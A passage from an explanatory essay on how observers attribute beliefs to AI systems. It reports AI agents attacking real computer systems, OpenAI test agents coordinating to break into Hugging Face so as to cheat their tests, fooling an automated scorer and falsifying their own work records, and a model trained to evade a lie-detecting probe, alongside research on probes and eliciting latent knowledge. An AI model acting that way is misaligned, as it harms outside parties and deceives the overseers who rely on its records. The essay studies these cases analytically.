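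The attack itself also doesn't show that the model had earlier believed the company was simulated. None of the four runs stopped after the model recognised the truth. If the model was about as likely to attack under either belief, the attack isn't evidence for either. The evidence for the earlier belief is what the model had been told and what it wrote in its reasoning. Smith and his co-authors consider written reasoning a sound guide for the models of 2025, which could do little complicated planning without it, but they warn that it doesn't always reflect how the model actually reasoned.

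In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that 15 real systems then ran. One of these systems belonged to a security company that the model had never heard of. When the model released the software, it had no belief about that company in particular, unless the latitudinarians are right that any description that picks out a thing is enough for a belief about it. Later, when automated scanners began to run the software, the model took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

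Mythos 5 had considered that it might be on the real internet. It wrote that its plan would then be "NOT okay", but argued itself back to the view that it was in a simulation. Its reasons were that it didn't recognise the genuine authorities vouching for its connections, and that the systems gave the year as 2026. The second reason suggests a mistake that no human participant would make. If the model's training text ended before 2026, the correct date could have looked fake to it. Anthropic thinks that a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. An observer who relies on what she would have thought herself may therefore suspect that the model knew all along, as people suspect Otto of having some hidden reason for ignoring the red light.

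The third incident provides better behavioural evidence. An internal research model treated the machines it reached as simulated until it noticed that one had no connection with the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped. Its actions changed when its stated belief changed, as one would expect if the belief had been guiding them. This was a single run, not a controlled experiment, as Anthropic says of all three incidents.

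### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and may not even have thought of its work as cheating. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That description compares what the agents did with what OpenAI wanted, and leaves open what the agents believed.

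METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to the investigators, the agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat on its tests and because they were generally inclined to help one another. If so, *Fortune*'s description was wrong, because these agents knew which company they were attacking and did not think that their task allowed it.

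The agents did have a false belief about how OpenAI would score the tests. They had found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. As far as METR could tell, no such check existed, and they could have got full marks just by handing in the answers. The situation resembles a false-belief task, because an observer who knew how the scoring worked, and projected that knowledge onto the agents, would have expected them to hand in their answers and stop. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason they gave for joining the attack. The agents' behaviour and reasoning both support attributing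 this false belief to them, and the behaviour would be hard to explain otherwise.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. People at OpenAI could read those records, so it is true that the agents tried to falsify something their developer might rely on. That doesn't show that they meant to deceive anyone at OpenAI. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote only about tricking the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

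It is less clear what the agents meant by permission. They had set up their own rules, under which one agent could tell the others to hold off. One agent that had gained access to an outside service noted that the group had not forbidden using it beyond Hugging Face. In the published version, the agent adds, in effect, that it was free to see what it could reach. This passage is a paraphrase, because OpenAI had limited how much of the original reasoning METR could quote, and the investigators put the remark about being free in special brackets to show they were unsure what the agent meant. The agent may have believed that its peers allowed this without believing that OpenAI did, and a report that it "thought it was allowed to" would not distinguish between the two.

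Another agent, which had named itself PHASEONE[big] (METR's brackets replace part of the name), asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to attack in their tests. It wrote in its own message that the two were probably separate, but an observer who saw only the search might conclude that it believed in the link. The search shows only that the agent thought the possibility worth checking. METR describes it as hoping for a link, although METR also writes in a footnote that some agents "believed this".

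Names like PHASEONE[big] are new names of the kind Lederman and Mahowald discuss, because no human had used them for these agents. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the group's projects. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit, when they had a fuller set of transcripts. They could then trace almost any message to its author, and found that a name usually stood for the same agent throughout.

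Their findings about belief rest on about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of this material. They could not question the internal model that had done most of the work in the attack. One could test whether its belief about the scorer was guiding it by telling it that nobody would read the record of its work and seeing whether it handed in its answers.

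## Can an AI system's beliefs be read from its internal states?

Telling an agent that nobody will read its records would still test only its behaviour, but someone with full access to a neural network can also record every number it computes while it processes a sentence. They can change some of those numbers to see how the network's answer changes, then reset it and repeat. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking for a language model's beliefs in these numbers, because its behaviour provides much less evidence than a person's does. But the observer has to supply descriptions of the numbers, because they come with none.

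### Training a probe

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read some property from a network's internal activity. An observer who wants a probe for truth goes through these steps:

1. She collects sentences that she can check, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country", and labels each one true or false.
2. She runs each sentence through the language model and records the activity at one layer of the network. She usually does this at the last word, because the activity at earlier words can't reflect what comes after them.
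3. She fits a classifier that receives this activity, without the sentence, and gives a number between 0 and 1. She adjusts it until its outputs are as close as possible to her labels.
4. She tests it on other sentences that she has labelled.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell ran a probe experiment in 2023 with 6,084 sentences on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that a probe tested on cities, for example, couldn't succeed just by having learned facts about cities. The probes did fairly well.

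Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that such a probe learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only where the labeller was right. Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts includes the sentence that humans have five senses, which isn't clearly true. Suppose the sentence is labelled "true", but the model represents it as false because its training text also covered the sense of balance. A probe that read the model correctly would then be scored as wrong on that sentence.

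The observer labels a probe's training sentences according to her own beliefs, and the categories "true" and "false" are her concepts. A model might instead sort sentences by how reliable their likely source is. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing truth probes rest on flawed assumptions. The probe they propose has more than two categories, but the observer still has to choose them.

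### A thousand correct answers

Suppose an observer labels 1,000 sentences that she can check, and her probe classifies all of them correctly. The probe may be detecting whether the model takes a sentence to be true, or whether an informed person would say it. Representing the second property would be useful for a system that learned to predict human text. The observer is an informed person, so both properties give the same labels on these sentences.

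| Sentence | Does the model take it to be true? | Would an informed person say it? | Observer's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripoli is a city in Libya. | Yes | Yes | True |
| Rome is the name of a country. | No | No | False |
| People use only 10% of their brains. | No | No | False |
| This program contains no errors. | No | Yes | None |

The program in the last row contains an error that the model has detected but no human reviewer would find. A probe for what the model takes to be true would give this sentence a value near 0, a probe for what an informed person would say would give it a value near 1, and a probe that relied equally on both properties would give it 0.5. All three would have a perfect score on the 1,000 labelled sentences.

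Labelling another 10,000 sentences of the same kind wouldn't help. The observer needs a sentence on which the two properties differ, but if she could label it correctly, an informed person could too, so the properties wouldn't differ on it. She can rule out some other properties. For example, she knows that the sentence about brains is a popular myth, so she can use it to separate what is true from what many people believe. Levinstein and Herrmann list many more candidates, such as "true and easily verified online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". They think that nobody could exclude all of them and still label the sentences correctly.

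They also found a simpler failure when they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the sentences were true, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Layer of the network | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 83% | 41% | 53% |
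| Fourth from last | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| Eighth from last | 81% | 37% | 60% |

The further training included the original facts and 550 negated sentences about companies. A probe that always ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, so the first probes seem to have ignored it much of the time. Herrmann and Levinstein report that these failures led other researchers to look for representations that stay consistent when sentences contain "not" or "and". This approach deals with negation but doesn't help with the program in the last row of the observer's list.

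### A method without labels

A year before Azaria and Mitchell's work, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels altogether. They relied on the fact that a clear question can't have both "Yes" and "No" as its right answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?", writes it out once with each answer, and records the network's activity for both versions. It then subtracts the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it fits a probe that makes this quantity as small as possible, on average:

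[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" version being true, and p(no) is the same for the "No" version. The first term is 0 if the two add up to 1. The second term stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The total is 0.25 if the probe gives 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 if it gives 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 if it gives 0.99 and 0.01. Levinstein and Herrmann observe that this scoring favours extreme probabilities even if the model is unsure, so the probe can't measure how strongly a model believes something.

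Burns and colleagues tried the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, their probes answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they began the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model did not fall. This was early evidence that a probe could find correct answers in a model's internal states even when the model's output was wrong.

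The formula doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "yes". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. This requires knowing the right answers, but they also describe a way to decide without them.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts and their negations, the probes made the formula's total very small but were right only 50 to 57% of the time. At the last layer, the probes gave an average of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, so they were detecting the word "not". These sentences were simpler than the ones Burns and colleagues used, so the failure doesn't overturn the original results.

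Levinstein and Herrmann object more generally that many properties other than truth fit the formula. For example, a sentence either is or isn't both true and commonly believed, so the probabilities of those two possibilities also add up to 1. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related point that although the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, the next most prominent difference may not be the model's knowledge either.

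### When does an internal state count as a belief?

Even a probe that always gave the right answer might not be reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. All the man's information comes from his uncle, but the man's forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares based on his own, opposite predictions. A probe may likewise extract correct answers from activity that the model uses in some other way or doesn't use at all.

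Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy requires it to be right about most matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence requires it to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
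- Uniformity requires the same method of reading it to work for different subjects, such as numbers and cities.
- Use requires the model to rely on it in producing its answers.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with the principle of charity. They considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, which would be closer to Lewis's version of the principle, but decided that truth is easier to test. This is practical, but it means the observer again compares the model's beliefs with her own. They accept that the standard may not suit a model trained on specially written text. If the text was full of falsehoods, the model might believe all of it and fail the test.

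To apply the coherence condition, the observer must decide which sentences mean the same. Humans don't always meet the condition, even with synonyms such as "lawyer" and "attorney", but an extreme failure makes it hard to attribute any belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The model met the condition of use quite well, but someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably have completed that sentence with its name.

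Chalmers's best example of use comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game and fitted probes that identified, from its activity, which squares held black or white tiles. They then changed the activity for a black tile on square e4 to the activity for a white one, and the network's next moves suited a board with a white tile there. This is much stronger evidence than the probes' accuracy alone, because it shows that the network relied on what the probes had found.

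### Chalmers's thought log

A probe for truth, or for one square of a board, gives the observer a single item at a time. Chalmers would like a complete record. He calls the wider project propositional interpretability, which means explaining a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or having the goal of winning a game. Its long-term aim is a "thought log", which for a chess program might begin like this:

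> Goal: I win this game.
> Judgement (probability 0.8): If I move the queen to f8, I will win.
> Goal: I move the queen to f8.

Chalmers argues that a list of the concepts active in a system isn't enough to show what it believes. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition, such as that banks often refuse loans to a certain group, isn't enough, because the system might believe it or have it as a goal. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat has a goal.

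Existing methods supply parts of such a log. Probes mostly read belief-like states. The observer usually needs a separate probe for each proposition and has to know when that proposition is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues partly avoided this in 2024 by using one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. With these they could read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only in a small artificial world.

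A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to re-describe another network's activity using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at once. It doesn't require a list of propositions in advance. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied one with 34 million units to Claude 3 Sonnet. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

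The observer still has to interpret each unit. Just under half of them seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. The researchers gave the name "sycophancy" to a unit that was active when the model flattered people. Chalmers notes that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the observer's word describes what the model is doing but may not describe anything the model represents.

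A model's written reasoning is the closest thing to a ready-made thought log, because it already consists of sentences. But it isn't always faithful, and Chalmers thinks it probably leaves out a great deal.

### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tested several of these methods as lie detectors, since a lie requires a difference between what a model believes and what it asserts. Anthropic reported in 2025 on its Alignment Science Blog that simply asking a model whether its own statements were truthful was hard to beat. This method had a 0.82 chance of scoring a randomly chosen lie as more likely to be a lie than a randomly chosen honest statement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method, which used a model with extra training in honesty as the judge, reached 0.88.

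To test a detector, researchers need examples in which they already know what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a set of conversations in which a reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The rule is sensible, but it assumes that the model still believes its usual answer after receiving the instruction. Smith and colleagues think the main obstacle to research on detecting deception is that such examples are hard to label.

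*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tried to solve this by producing 13 models with hidden beliefs, verified in the models' written reasoning and on tasks outside their training. It compared four detectors: two probes, one detector based on the probabilities of the model's words, and a judge that read the model's reasoning. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models with hidden beliefs, the probes and the word-probability detector did much worse.

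Only the judge still performed well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when lies and honest replies counted equally. Cooney attributes this partly to his having selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning, which the judge read. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

A model might also learn to evade a probe. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading knowledge that a model won't reveal, and includes a model trained to evade the method. The paper recommends combining the method with other checks. A probe that works on a model today may therefore stop working if later training rewards the model for avoiding detection.

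### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all these tests the researchers knew the right answers. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center asked how developers could train a system to report what it knows about things they can't check. They called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the person asking.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that sends its operator camera pictures and laser measurements. She can't interpret the laser measurements, so the drone may have a much better estimate of an object's size and distance than she does, although both have the same data.

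If developers train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions in English, by rewarding answers they judge correct, it could learn to translate what the system represents into words. It could also learn to simulate a human, by working out what a person would conclude from the pictures and saying that. As long as the developers' judgements are right, the translator and the simulator give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They differ only where people would be wrong, which is where the developers most need the translator. The probe in the example of the 1,000 sentences had the same problem.

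Friedl and colleagues state the problem mathematically. They describe the world as a set of variables connected by causes, and the system's beliefs as its own model of those variables. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of a variable, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken signal gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. Their main results rest on these assumptions:

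1. The world and the system's model contain the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them.
2. The system isn't mistaken about what it observes.
3. The developers can reward answers only on the basis of what they themselves can observe.
4. The system is "robustly capable", which means that it chooses the answers with the highest expected reward across the whole range of situations in question.

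A sufficiently capable system with enough information will be truthful whenever it is honest. But rewarding true answers fails to train honesty if developers make mistakes that the system can predict. Suppose an engineer rewards a system for judging whether programs are correct, but usually misses one kind of error. The system assigns a probability of 0.95 that a particular program contains such an error, and 0.9 that the engineer will call the program correct. Answering "correct" then has a 0.9 chance of earning the reward, and answering "incorrect" has a 0.1 chance, so the system maximizes its expected reward by giving an answer it considers almost certainly false.

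Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer makes predictable mistakes in training, every robustly capable system will be dishonest. By their definition, a single dishonest answer makes a system dishonest, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Random mistakes do less harm. If the engineer were wrong about one program in ten at random, he would call this program incorrect with a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, and the system would still do best to answer honestly.

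The impossibility theorem concerns an engineer who makes no mistakes at all during training. The argument runs as follows:

1. During training, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer thinks" always earn the same reward.
2. Outside training, there is at least one kind of situation in which the engineer would be wrong.
3. A system that aims to match the engineer does perfectly in training but gives the wrong answer there.
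4. If the training procedure is indifferent between systems that do perfectly in training, it may produce this one.

So no such procedure can guarantee an honest system. The theorem doesn't show how likely the dishonest one is, and developers might get an honest system anyway. It also depends heavily on the indifference in the last step. It wouldn't apply to a procedure that favoured translators over simulators, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work might use a system's internal states to provide feedback. But developers who fit a probe for this will need labels, which will come from sentences they can check.

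The proof resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. Their rival accounts of a man always predict the same behaviour, whereas a translator and a simulator will eventually give different answers. If the engineer and the system both called the program correct and it crashes a year later, the developers will have some evidence that they trained a simulator, unless the system also missed the error.

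### When the system has different concepts

Friedl and colleagues' first assumption excludes cases where the system's concepts don't correspond to ours, which Christiano and his co-authors call ontology mismatch. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something with no counterpart in the system's model of the world.

Suppose an AI forecasting system has no concept of a storm but uses a category S to predict the weather. On 980 of the last 1,000 days, S matched what a meteorologist would have said about whether there was a storm. A probe for "storm" that had in fact found S would be 98% accurate, and the other 20 days would look like errors. But if all 20 were days of violent wind without rain or thunder, the system may have been grouping weather differently rather than making mistakes about storms, much as the man who calls a ketch a yawl may mean something else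 by the word. If the reporter translates S as "storm", it will mislead people on those days.

An observer who notices the pattern can invent a word for S and explain it. Chalmers expects that a thought log may need new notation for propositions that neither we nor the system can express in words. But until she notices the pattern, S isn't among the hypotheses she considers. A sparse autoencoder might pick out S before anyone has thought of it, but she could easily leave the unit for S among those that nobody can interpret.

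Chalmers quotes a passage in which Lewis wants to know what Karl believes, both as Karl could express it in his own language and as we could express it in ours. Chalmers doesn't connect this with de re and de dicto reports, but a probe's finding seems closer to a de re report. When the Othello probe detects a black tile on e4, the observer can report that the network takes that square to have a black tile on it. The observer chose the words "square" and "black", and the network may have nothing that matches them.

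The comparison isn't exact. In the report that Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy, the speaker supplies the name "Ortcutt", but "is a spy" still has to fit what Ralph thinks. With the probe, the observer also supplies the predicate, "black", so her report is more like Armstrong's report about the dog and its master, which Stich thought would need a new verb.

For Othello, the observer can at least test her predicate. The network may represent whether a tile belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the tile is black. If she has recorded only positions with Black to move, the two descriptions give the same label for every tile. She can distinguish them by adding positions with White to move, where they give opposite labels. She can check a tile's colour and whose turn it is for herself, unlike the error in the program.
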